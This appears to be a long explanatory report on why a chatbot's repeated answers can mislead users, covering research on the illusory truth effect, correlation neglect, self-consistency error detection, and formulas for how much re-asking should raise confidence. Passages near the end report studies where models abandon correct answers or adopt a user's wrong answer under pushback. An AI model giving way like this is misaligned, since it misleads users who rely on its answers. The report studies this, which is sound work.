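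A false claim can therefore leave people unable to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. O'Donnell and colleagues did not test whether three mentions weaken the link more than one does, so this result is about misinformation in general, not repetition.

People can also become more confident in an error by repeating it themselves. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2022), in *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort*, interviewed 56 people about a filmed assault, once straight afterwards and again two weeks later. Half of them had to write down everything they remembered on four occasions between the interviews, and this made them more confident in their incorrect memories. A gardener who copies the false instruction onto a recipe card and later explains it to a friend may similarly become surer of it, although the study's participants were recalling something they had watched,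 not advice they had read.

### One account sharing the same headline

Eyewitness experiments do not separate belief from memory, since a person may choose a false detail because it has replaced the true one in their memory. Pillai and Fazio (2024), in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, asked people directly about truth. In three experiments, 718 Americans read a long series of news headlines, some of them three times, and then rated how true those headlines and some new ones were.

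The first experiment compared exact repetition with different outlets' versions of the same story. The second compared one social media user sharing a headline three times with three users sharing it once each. The third combined the two, comparing one user's exact repetitions with different users' paraphrases. Repetition raised belief in every case, and neither the wording nor the number of users made a difference, although Pillai and Fazio had expected exact repetition to have more effect than paraphrase.

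This is the closest existing test of whether a single source's repetition affects perceived truth. But the repeated headlines were scattered among dozens of others, so readers could discount a repetitive user only if they remembered who had shared each one, and many probably didn't try. Someone talking to a chatbot doesn't need to keep track of sources, because every answer comes from the chatbot.

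### Correlation neglect

Economists and psychologists use the term "correlation neglect" for treating reports that share an origin as if they were independent. For example, if three gardening blogs recommend boiling beans and all took the advice from one book, a reader who treats them as three separate pieces of evidence is making this mistake.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes mathematically how the same mistake can arise between a person and an AI system. The person has an estimate, gets another from the AI, and takes agreement between them as confirmation. She is right to do so if the two estimates share no information. The more information they share, the less the AI's estimate adds, and she also counts the shared information twice. A gardener who half remembers the boiling method from a web page could make this mistake if the chatbot was trained on the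 same page.

In *Any consensus will do*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2018) tested how people treat agreement that comes from one original source. They had 240 adults read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. Some participants read one optimistic and one pessimistic article. The rest read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one, and the optimistic articles either each cited a different expert or all cited the same one. Everyone then rated their agreement with the optimistic view from 0 to 100.

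Four experts raised agreement by 15 points compared with the balanced pair of articles, and one expert cited four times raised it by 13. The difference was not statistically significant. Inattention doesn't seem to explain the single expert's effect, because the increase grew to 16 points when Yousif and colleagues left out the people who were worst at recognising the experts' names.

One could defend these participants because four journalists who choose the same expert may each have checked what the expert said. In a second experiment, Yousif and colleagues therefore replaced the articles with essays on a Swedish tax proposal by students who were in no position to check anything. Agreement rose by 8 points whether there was one original source or four. Even then, four students might have picked the same source because it was the most convincing, and Yousif and colleagues leave open whether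 people ought to discount such agreement. A chatbot's restatement is harder to defend as evidence because there is no second writer who could have chosen the same source.

In Yousif, Aboody and Keil's *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), participants were as confident in conclusions that came from one original source as in conclusions that came from several, even right after saying that several independent sources were more believable.

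People do sometimes discount repetition. *Sensitivity to evidential dependencies in judgments under uncertainty* (Xie and Hayes, 2022) describes a study in which hearing further retellings of one employee's single mistake did not change people's opinion of the employee's competence. The stories were plainly all about one event. An obvious common origin might also help users discount a chatbot's repetition, but it may not be enough, since the single origin was just as obvious to the students who read three identical copies of one email.

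### Heavy repetition and distrusted sources

Most of these experiments stopped at three or four repetitions. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) went up to ten. Participants saw one social media post for genetically modified crops and one against, then three rounds of three posts in favour. For some participants, every supporting post cited the same expert, and for others, each cited a different one. At the start and after each round, participants rated how far they agreed that the crops were a good idea.

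After the first round, agreement had risen by similar amounts in both groups. It then stayed level among those who kept reading about the same expert but continued to rise among those who read about new ones. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, showed the same pattern. The two experiments had 132 and 146 participants after the researchers excluded people who misremembered which experts they had seen, so the results describe readers who had noticed whether the expert changed.

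In Connor Desai and colleagues' study, agreement with the single expert levelled off but did not fall. Participants who read about one expert ten times still agreed more than they had at the start. These ratings don't support the study's conclusion that excessive repetition can weaken belief.

Other research suggests that repetition can reduce belief. One possible reason is reactance, the resistance people feel when someone seems to be pressing them to think or act a certain way. Connor Desai and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Koch and Zerback, who suggested that frequent repetition makes a statement look like an attempt to persuade, which arouses distrust. They also cite a 2017 study by Ernst, Kühne and Wirth, in which too much repetition made negative messages less credible. Hassan and Barber saw no such drop in belief when they showed people trivia up to 27 times, perhaps because nobody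 has anything to gain from convincing people of facts such as lithium being the lightest metal.

If people resist repetition because they suspect a motive, a chatbot may be able to repeat itself more than an advertiser can before they object. The chatbot restates its advice mostly in response to the gardener's own questions, so the repetition may not feel like pressure. A chatbot that added the same advice to every reply without being asked might be more irritating. Nobody seems to have tested either case.

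Distrusting a source weakens the effect of repetition most when the distrust is there from the first exposure. The dissertation *Examining the Role of Social Information* reports five experiments with trustworthy and untrustworthy sources. Hearing a statement first from an untrustworthy source made it less believable later than hearing it first from a trustworthy one, especially if the untrustworthy source was memorable or very unreliable. But once people had heard a statement, hearing it again made it more believable even when the second source was untrustworthy.

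The effect of repetition on the gardener therefore depends on whether they trust the first source of the claim. Someone who distrusts chatbots before asking about beans should gain less confidence from a restatement. Someone who first heard the boiling-water bath advice from a trusted aunt may find it more convincing after a chatbot repeats it, even if they don't trust the chatbot.

### What to expect from a user of one chatbot

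The first few restatements will probably make the gardener somewhat more confident, even though they obviously come from one chatbot. The main reason to expect this is the second experiment by Foster and colleagues, in which participants rated their confidence in claims they had no other way of judging. Further restatements would probably add little. A restatement might have more influence if the gardener returned to the conversation days later, when the advice was still familiar but any initial doubts about the chatbot were half forgotten.

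Repetition could have a smaller effect in a chat than in the experiments, because a chat contains fewer distractions and the user may have asked for the answer again. The effect could also be larger if users think of a chatbot as a summary of everything on the internet, because even its first answer would then seem to come from many sources. Researchers could test these possibilities by showing people the same repeated answer and telling them it came from one chatbot, one person or several people.

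Consistency may itself be persuasive. According to O'Donnell and colleagues, Foster and colleagues suggested that a witness who tells the same story three times seems more credible for not having changed it. Trusting consistency is reasonable with human witnesses, since someone making up a story may forget the details. The gardener might likewise assume that a chatbot that was guessing would have changed its answer by now. Whether that assumption is safe depends on why chatbots repeat their answers.

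## Why do chatbots give the same wrong answer again, and can it be detected?

A chatbot that is only guessing how to can green beans should give different answers in different conversations. Researchers therefore look for language models' mistakes by asking a question several times and distrusting the answer if it varies. This catches many errors but misses those that are the same every time, which are the ones a user is most likely to see repeated.

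### Agreement as a sign of correctness

Majority voting made agreement among a model's answers a popular test of correctness. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted models to write out their reasoning before answering, sampled many solutions to the same problem, and kept the most common final answer. One problem describes a cyclist on a 60-mile trip who stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and asks how far apart the stops are. With greedy decoding, the model PaLM incorrectly answered 40 miles. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25 miles, by different steps. If five samples gave 25, 40, 25, 45 and 25, the vote would return 25.

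Voting helps if a problem has one right answer and the wrong solutions reach different answers. Wang and colleagues expected correct solutions to agree more often than faulty ones. With 40 samples per problem, voting raised PaLM's accuracy on a set of school math problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. The answer was also more often right when more of the samples agreed, and they suggested using this agreement to estimate the model's certainty.

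Votes are easy to count when the answers are numbers, but two sentences can give the same answer in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping answers by meaning. Their method samples several answers to a question, usually ten. A language model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. The last step is to calculate how widely the answers spread across the groups. In the simplest version, if *p*_c is the share of samples in group *c*, the semantic entropy is

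*SE* = −Σ *p*_c ln *p*_c

The result is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and it grows as they diverge. Here are three invented sets of five answers to the gardener's question:

| Five sampled answers | Majority vote | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All five recommend a pressure canner | Pressure canner (right) | 0 |
| Three recommend a boiling-water bath, one a pressure canner, one the oven | Boiling-water bath (wrong) | 0.95 |
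| All five recommend a boiling-water bath | Boiling-water bath (wrong) | 0 |

In the second case the vote gives a wrong answer, but the gardener could at least tell from the high entropy that the answer is unreliable. In the third case the gardener has no such warning, because the entropy is the same as for five right answers.

Researchers usually rate such a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to find wrong answers that are arbitrary. For example, a model asked about a drug's target may sometimes name one protein and sometimes another. They warned that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong because it has learned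 a common misconception.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these consistent mistakes in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's greedy answer to a question and sampled 15 more answers. They classed a wrong greedy answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples shared its meaning, and as an inconsistent error otherwise.

This definition is strict. A chatbot that recommends the boiling-water bath in 90% of its answers would do so 15 times in a row only about 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵). A user could therefore see the same error in many conversations even though it doesn't count as self-consistent. However, Tan and colleagues sampled at a setting that favours the most probable tokens, which makes answers more alike.

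The study compared nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Larger models were therefore wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they were more likely to repeat the same wrong answer every time.

Tan and colleagues then tested several detectors on each kind of error. These are the AUROC scores for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions:

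| Detection method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe of the model's internal state | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Probes of two models combined | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors, but it did slightly worse than guessing on self-consistent ones. This can happen because right answers sometimes vary between samples, while self-consistent errors hardly ever do, so the right answers get the more suspicious scores.

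Part of this collapse is true by definition, since the researchers sorted errors by agreement and then tested a detector that measures agreement. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) points out the same circularity in its own experiment, which used four small models and three samples per question. In one example, a model asked what sport Masahito Noto plays answered baseball three times, but the right answer is football. A measure of agreement scored 0.34 to 0.55 on errors that most samples repeated, and 0.80 to 0.96 on errors that varied. When Darshan and colleagues switched to measures they had not used to sort the errors, the gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29, but it remained for every model and question set.

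Token probabilities and probes, in the table's other rows, also did worse on self-consistent errors, even though they don't compare samples. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) conclude more generally that existing techniques detect consistency rather than correctness.

A probe is a small neural network that learns from examples marked right or wrong. It takes as input the numbers that a language model computes internally while processing an answer. Tan and colleagues improved on this with a cross-model probe. They gave the question and the first model's answer to a second model, trained another probe on the second model's internal numbers, and combined the two scores:

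score = (1 − λ) × *s*_first + λ × *s*_second

The researchers chose the weight λ by testing different values on separate data. The method works because the second model often does not make the same error as the first. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

That figure compares a medium-sized model with a much larger one, so two equally capable models might overlap more. The size of the second model also explains some of the improvement. When Qwen2.5-7B produced the answers, its own probe scored 0.83 on self-consistent errors in SciQ. Adding a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised the score to 0.85, and adding one with 70 billion raised it to 0.88. The larger Llama model's probe scored 0.87 alone.

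Self-consistent errors are therefore detectable to some extent, but not by a user who can only ask again. The cross-model probe requires access to the internals of both models and a set of answers that someone has already marked as right or wrong. It also works less well on questions unlike those it was trained on. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's score on SciQ fell from 0.87 to 0.83 when Tan and colleagues trained the probe on trivia questions instead of SciQ questions.

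### Newer models

Tan and colleagues tested models from 2024. Current models make fewer mistakes, but many of those mistakes are just as stable. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from a pool of 800 finance questions, mostly from professional exams. They altered the questions in up to ten ways, such as by rewording them, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text, and made three versions for each kind of change.

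Of all the wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent, scoring at least 0.8 out of 1 for agreement between versions. Of these, 78% (nearly half of all errors) were identical in every version. Translation into Spanish, French or German made little difference, since 80% of the consistent errors in that test were identical in every version. This suggests that many of the errors come from what the model has learned about finance rather than from the question's phrasing.

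Agreement still helped predict whether an answer was correct in this study. Highly consistent answers were wrong about 6% of the time, and the rest about 34% of the time. But highly consistent answers were so common that they accounted for most of the errors.

These results have two weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues counted 23,170 results from only 800 questions, so one repeated mistake can be counted many times. The answer key can also be wrong, which makes a model that is consistently right look consistently wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* notes that a few of its science questions looked ambiguous or had the wrong answer listed. As models improve, such questions will make up a growing share of their apparent errors. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), automatic scoring marked 52 of 61 consistent results on hard tasks as wrong, but only about 70% of these seem to have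 been repeated mistakes by the model.

Some evidence depends less on how stable right answers are. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models had to follow tangled paths in an image and give a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 47% for GPT-5.4 and 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. There are tens of thousands of possible sequences, so chance can't explain this.

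*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, is less convincing. GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely to get the second version of a case wrong if it had got the first wrong, and a Gemini model was 10.7 times as likely. The study concludes that most errors come from false beliefs rather than random variation. But some cases are probably harder than others, and a model that guessed on the hard ones would also tend to fail both versions. The figures also don't show whether the model gave the same wrong answer both times.

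Evidence also suggests that many errors vary from one sample to the next. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on the admission exam for US law schools. On one official exam, voting over five samples corrected none of the few errors made by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, though, it raised GPT-5's score from 97.3% to 99.0%, correcting 18 of about 28 errors. The share of errors that a model always repeats depends on the questions, and nobody seems to have measured it for the everyday advice people ask chatbots for.

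Hard questions seem to be the worst case. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's 50 samples agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. For 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tested it, even though they wrote their own prompts. In a smaller test with ten samples for each of 48 questions, the equivalent error rate was 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for the mid-range Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus, the more expensive model, repeated its answers more often but was not more accurate.

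### Where repeated errors come from

The most obvious explanation is that the model has learned the error. People have long written that boiling is good enough for green beans, and a model trained to predict their text may learn to give the same advice. Tan and colleagues suggest two possible causes, common misconceptions in the training data and biases from later stages of training, but leave the question open. None of these studies traced a repeated error to the text that produced it.

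If a model has learned to favour a wrong answer, asking it several times and taking a majority vote makes the result less accurate. Suppose a chatbot gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A single answer has a 40% chance of being right, but the majority of five has only a 32% chance. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting reduced accuracy on 57% of the GPQA Diamond questions for one small model and on 66% for another.

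In multiple-choice tests, models also repeat answers for a reason that has little to do with knowledge. They favour some positions in the list, so part of their agreement comes from the option's letter rather than its content. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports that when the options were shuffled, GPT-4.1's majority vote chose the same content in every order for only 56% of the questions. This cause doesn't apply to the gardener's open question, so multiple-choice tests may overstate how often chatbots repeat themselves in ordinary use.

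Many current chatbots write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and this seems to make their remaining errors more repetitive. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning. Because the same model produced both sets of answers, differences in training or size can't explain the results. Each model answered each problem eight times, and Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem would match:

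*C* = Σ *n*_a(*n*_a − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Here *n* is the number of wrong answers and *n*_a is the number of them that are *a*. If five of the eight answers are wrong, and four of these are 12 and one is 15, *C* is (4 × 3) / (5 × 4), or 0.6.

Reasoning raised *C* in all ten comparisons (two models on five sets of problems). For the larger model, *C* rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on competition mathematics and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, which could have distorted the comparison by leaving errors only on the hardest problems. But *C* still rose when the comparison was limited to problems on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. Nine of the ten comparisons had enough of these problems, and *C* rose in all nine.

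A user of a reasoning model should therefore see fewer errors, but those errors are more likely to be repeated when the user asks again. With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%, a large improvement overall. Training can also make a model's answers to the same question agree more without making them more accurate, which may be why GPT-4.1 was so consistent.

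In medicine, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models that applied concepts more consistently were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after allowing for benchmark scores. Consistency helps when a model has learned something correctly, but it also lets one misconception affect many answers.

### Challenging an answer that is still in view

All of these causes apply when a user asks again in a fresh conversation. When the chatbot restates an answer in the same conversation, the earlier text is another cause. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model is less likely to change an answer that is visible to it.

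The user's next message can make a model less likely to repeat its answer. Tran tested several such messages on small models. Asking again or agreeing with the model corrected almost no errors. Saying "I think that's wrong" made the models change their answers more often, but did not move them towards the right ones. Naming the right answer corrected many errors, whether or not the message also said that the model was wrong. Naming a plausible wrong answer also overturned many right ones.

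The models mostly responded to the answer in the user's message, not to the objection. When Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 8B corrected themselves, they copied the user's wording in 70–91% of cases on two of the question sets. This puts novices at a disadvantage, because a gardener who doesn't know the right answer can only object or ask again, while an experienced canner could correct the chatbot by mentioning a pressure canner.

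A change of answer under pressure might still be a useful sign that the first answer was wrong. In *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), models under repeated pressure changed up to 50% of their initially wrong answers by the fourth turn, but only about 10% of their right ones. If all chatbots behaved like this, seeing whether a chatbot kept its answer under pressure could help a user judge whether that answer was right.

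Saadat and Nemzer's results suggest the opposite for at least one newer model. When challenged, GPT-5.2 changed more than half of its right answers but corrected few of its wrong ones. The comparison is inexact because they counted only corrections, not changes from one wrong answer to another. Still, a user can't assume that a chatbot will keep a right answer and change a wrong one.

The length of the reply may explain some of the disagreement. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), how much room a model has to reply determines whether it gives in to a user's challenge or corrects itself. The researchers trained a probe to predict which wrong answers a model would correct, then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. When they cut the replies short, the probe worked weakly for all three small models (AUROC 0.57 to 0.69). Correcting an error and giving up a right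 answer therefore seem to come partly from the same general readiness to change when a model has no room to work through the question again.

### Do models rate repeated claims as truer?

Repetition can also affect how a model judges a claim it did not write. Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, ran the standard illusory truth experiment on 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated by GPT-3. GPT-3 has no memory between prompts, so the researchers included its earlier ratings in the second prompt. When a statement had already been rated for another quality, such as interest, its truth rating on a six-point scale was 0.26 points higher for people and 0.54 higher for GPT-3. The earlier rating had no effect in either group when it was also about truth.

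In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested four newer models. Each model played a social media user and went through five feeds of four posts. One post appeared in every feed, and the others appeared once. In the same conversation, the model then rated the repeated claim and three new ones from 1 to 7, for truth in some runs and for importance, interest or sentiment in others.

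| Model | Change in truth rating after repetition | Change in importance rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

Repetition raised Gemma's truth ratings more than its other ratings, as in the illusory truth effect. It raised all of Qwen's ratings, especially importance, so Bouleimen and colleagues attribute Qwen's change to general familiarity. This difference may not matter much to a user, since both models rated the repeated claim about one point higher for truth.

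The increase was larger for claims that a model rated as false when they were new. Bouleimen and colleagues fitted a line to each model's ratings. For Gemma at the more random of two sampling settings, it was

*r*′ = *r* + 0.87 − 0.37 × (*r* − 4)

where *r* is the rating of a claim when new and *r*′ is its rating after repetition. A claim that starts at 2 would rise to about 3.6, while one that starts at 6 would reach only 6.1. Repetition would thus do most for the claims that the model was otherwise most likely to reject.

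These numbers don't show that models have anything like processing fluency. They also come from role-play with small models, and GPT-5-nano's result shows that the effect is not inevitable. The other posts in the feed affected the ratings about as much as the claim itself did, so the same repetition might have a different effect in a conversation about canning.

A chatbot may become more likely to repeat a false claim when a user quotes it back. Suppose the gardener writes, "You said a boiling-water bath is safe, so how long should I boil the beans?" The false claim has now appeared again, and the user seems to accept it. Some models might rate the claim as truer because of the repetition. Tran's results suggest that the model may also adopt an answer because the user has stated it. The chatbot's repetition would then lead the user to repeat the claim, which would make the chatbot more likely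 to repeat it again. No study here tested this loop with a model's own false claims.

The same risk applies when a user asks again. If a gardener opens a new conversation and asks "Is a boiling-water bath safe for green beans?", the chatbot's earlier answer is gone, but the question still contains the claim. "How should I can green beans?" does not suggest an answer, so it is probably a better test of whether the chatbot would give the same advice again.

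## How much should a repeated answer raise a user's confidence?

In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its news is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, he was criticising the idea that a person could fix the meaning of a purely private word by remembering having defined it, since nothing else could confirm the memory. The comparison also fits a chatbot that repeats itself. The copies all come off the same press, so they would match whether the story was true or false, and their agreement is not evidence either way.

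Asking again is a slightly better test than checking a second copy of the same paper, because a chatbot that samples its answers could have answered differently. The repetition supports the answer only if the model is more likely to repeat a right answer than a wrong one. Siméon Denis Poisson found a similar rule for witnesses in 1837. In *English Translation of Poisson's "Recherches sur la probabilité des jugements"* (2019), a witness's report makes a fact more probable if the witness is right more than half the time, less probable if the witness is right less than half the time, and leaves the probability unchanged if the witness is right exactly half the time.

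### A formula for matching re-asks

Suppose a user asks a chatbot many questions, and its first answers fall into three groups. A share *c* are correct, and the chatbot repeats these every time. A share *s* are self-consistent errors, which it also repeats every time. The remaining share *u* are unstable errors, each with probability *r* of coming up again in a new conversation.

The user then re-asks each question *n* times and keeps only the answers that matched every time. All the correct answers remain, and so do all the self-consistent errors. An unstable error has a probability *r* of surviving one re-ask and *r*ⁿ of surviving *n* of them. The answers that remain are therefore a share *c* + *s* + *u* *r*ⁿ of the original ones, and *c* of these are correct:

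*P*(correct after *n* matches) = *c* / (*c* + *s* + *u* *r*ⁿ)

As *n* grows, *r*ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the probability approaches *c* / (*c* + *s*) without exceeding it, because re-asking removes unstable errors but not self-consistent ones.

To illustrate with invented numbers, let *c* = 0.7, *s* = 0.1, *u* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.3. The ceiling is then 0.7 / 0.8, or 87.5%. The last column of the table shows what a user would conclude by treating every match as independent evidence.

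| Matching re-asks | Probability that the answer is correct | Probability if every match were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 81% | 81% |
| 2 | 86% | 89% |
| 3 | 87% | 94% |
| 5 | 87% | 98% |

The last column comes from multiplying the odds that the answer is correct by the same number for each match. A correct answer always matches, while a wrong one matches with probability (0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3) / 0.3, or about 0.53. The first match is therefore 1.875 times as likely if the answer is correct, so it multiplies the odds by 1.875.

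Both users are right about the first match. One then commits correlation neglect by continuing to multiply the odds by 1.875 for each new match from the same chatbot, even though the first match has already removed most of the unstable errors. The second match should multiply the odds by only about 1.36, and the third by 1.12. After five matches, this user thinks the answer has less than a 2% chance of being wrong, but the true figure is still about 12.5%.

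Even so, the formula gives later matches slightly too much weight because it assumes that all unstable errors are equally unstable. If half of them recur 5% of the time and the other half 55%, the average is still 30%. But errors in the second group are much more likely to recur twice, so about 15% of all unstable errors pass two re-asks, rather than the 9% the formula gives.

The user also can't find out *s* by asking again, since a self-consistent error and a correct answer look the same. The ceiling depends heavily on *s*. With 70% of first answers correct, the ceiling is 93% if *s* is 0.05 and 78% if *s* is 0.2. If all the errors are self-consistent, the ceiling is 70%, and a repeated answer should not raise the user's confidence at all.

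### How much agreement is worth in practice

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* measures how well a model's agreement with itself predicts accuracy on GPQA Diamond. The table compares each model's accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on those where at least 80% of its samples gave the same answer. The Claude figures come from only 48 questions.

| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy when at least 80% of samples agreed |
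|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, writing out its reasoning | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 64% |

Repeated answers were more likely to be right by 14 percentage points for GPT-4.1-mini and 17 for Sonnet, but by only 4 for GPT-4.1 and 6 for Opus. GPT-4.1 and Opus repeated their answers on most questions, including many they got wrong, so repetition did little to distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

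A user who re-asks a question should expect to learn more from a changed answer than from a repeated one. The figures for GPT-4.1 imply that it was right on only about 35% of the questions where fewer than 80% of its samples agreed, 13 percentage points below its overall accuracy. In the formula, correct answers always recur, so a single mismatch would prove the first answer wrong. Real models sometimes vary on questions they usually get right, so a mismatch makes the first answer less likely to be correct but doesn't prove it wrong.

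A user can learn less from asking again when the model is more accurate. Suppose that a newer model has *c* = 0.90, *s* = 0.08 and *u* = 0.02. Its first answer is much more trustworthy than the older model's, but its ceiling is 0.90 / 0.98, or 92%. Matching answers can therefore add less than two percentage points, compared with up to 17.5 for the older model. The error rates of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on Zhang and colleagues' finance questions show something similar, implying that about 91% of all answers were right, compared with about 94% of the highly consistent ones. A user of a good chatbot should therefore be fairly confident in its first answer, and four more matching answers should raise that confidence only slightly.

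### When the earlier answer is still in view

A repeated answer is weaker evidence in the same conversation than in a new one, because the model's earlier answer makes it more likely to give that answer again. This raises *r* in the formula. If *r* reaches 1, every unstable error recurs and the denominator becomes *c* + *s* + *u*, which is 1. The probability that the answer is correct then stays at *c*, however often the chatbot repeats it.

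If *r* is 0.95 and the rest of the first set of numbers stays the same, one restatement raises the probability that the answer is correct from 70% to 71%, and five raise it to 73%. Nobody seems to have measured *r* for restatements in ordinary conversations. Nam and colleagues' experiments with planted answers suggest that it can be very close to 1.

If a user asks "are you sure?" and the chatbot keeps its answer, that can even be a reason to trust the answer less. In Saadat and Nemzer's test, 66.5% of GPT-5.2's first answers were right. If every wrong answer that it failed to correct had stayed the same, an answer it kept after the question would have had only a 50% chance of being right. The chance would have stayed at about 66.5% if about half of those uncorrected answers had changed to other wrong answers.

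### Asking a second model

The gardener could instead ask another company's chatbot. The classic argument for consulting several advisers is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Jury Theorems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states it for voters who choose between two options, each with the same better-than-even chance of being right, independently of the others. Among odd-numbered groups, the majority of a larger group is then more likely to be right than that of a smaller one, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

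If three independent voters are each right 82% of the time, their majority should be right 0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18, or 91%, of the time. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three language models that were each about this accurate at deciding the outcomes of prediction-market questions. Their majority vote was right less than 91% of the time. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means no tendency to fail on the same questions and 1 means complete overlap. When one model failed, the others often failed for the same reason, typically that the evidence they had retrieved was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading.

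According to the Stanford entry, voters who can't influence each other aren't necessarily independent, because anything that affects several of them at once, such as a misleading witness, makes them tend to be right or wrong together. Similarly, two chatbots that have never interacted may have learned the same myth about canning from the same web pages.

Repeated samples from one model seem to be an exception. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that if the prompt and settings stay fixed, the answers to one question really are independent draws. For a two-option question and advisers who are each right with probability *p*, the chance that *K* unanimous answers are right is

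1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᴷ)

With *p* = 0.7 and six matching answers, the formula gives 99.4%, far above the ceiling of 87.5%. The figures differ because *p* in the formula is the model's accuracy on that particular question, while the user knows at best its average accuracy over many questions. A model that is right 70% of the time overall may always be right about frost and always wrong about beans. Its answers about beans would then all be wrong even though they are independent draws.

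The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same dilemma for jury theorems. Holding fixed everything the voters share makes their votes independent, but on some questions the voters will then be more likely wrong than right. Voters may be right more often than not when averaged over questions, but then their votes are no longer independent. The entry rejects the idea that very large groups are even approximately infallible.

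Different models choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on more than 99% of their shared errors.

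Part of this overlap could come from the questions themselves, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the conclusion depends on how much agreement one expects by chance. Models naturally fail together on hard questions, and allowing for difficulty substantially weakened earlier findings of correlation and in some cases reversed them. That matters for deciding whether AI companies are making their models too alike, but it helps a user less, because someone who can't tell that a question is hard can't allow for its difficulty. If two chatbots give the gardener the same wrong answer, she is no better off if the cause is that canning is tricky than if both learned from the same page.

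Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that shows what this overlap costs. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

*P*(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is how often both models would be wrong if their errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap in their errors. If the models are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, they are both wrong on 9% of questions and both right on 49%. If each model picks at random among three wrong options when it errs, they give the same wrong answer on 3% of questions. An answer they agree on is then right 94% of the time (0.49 / 0.52).

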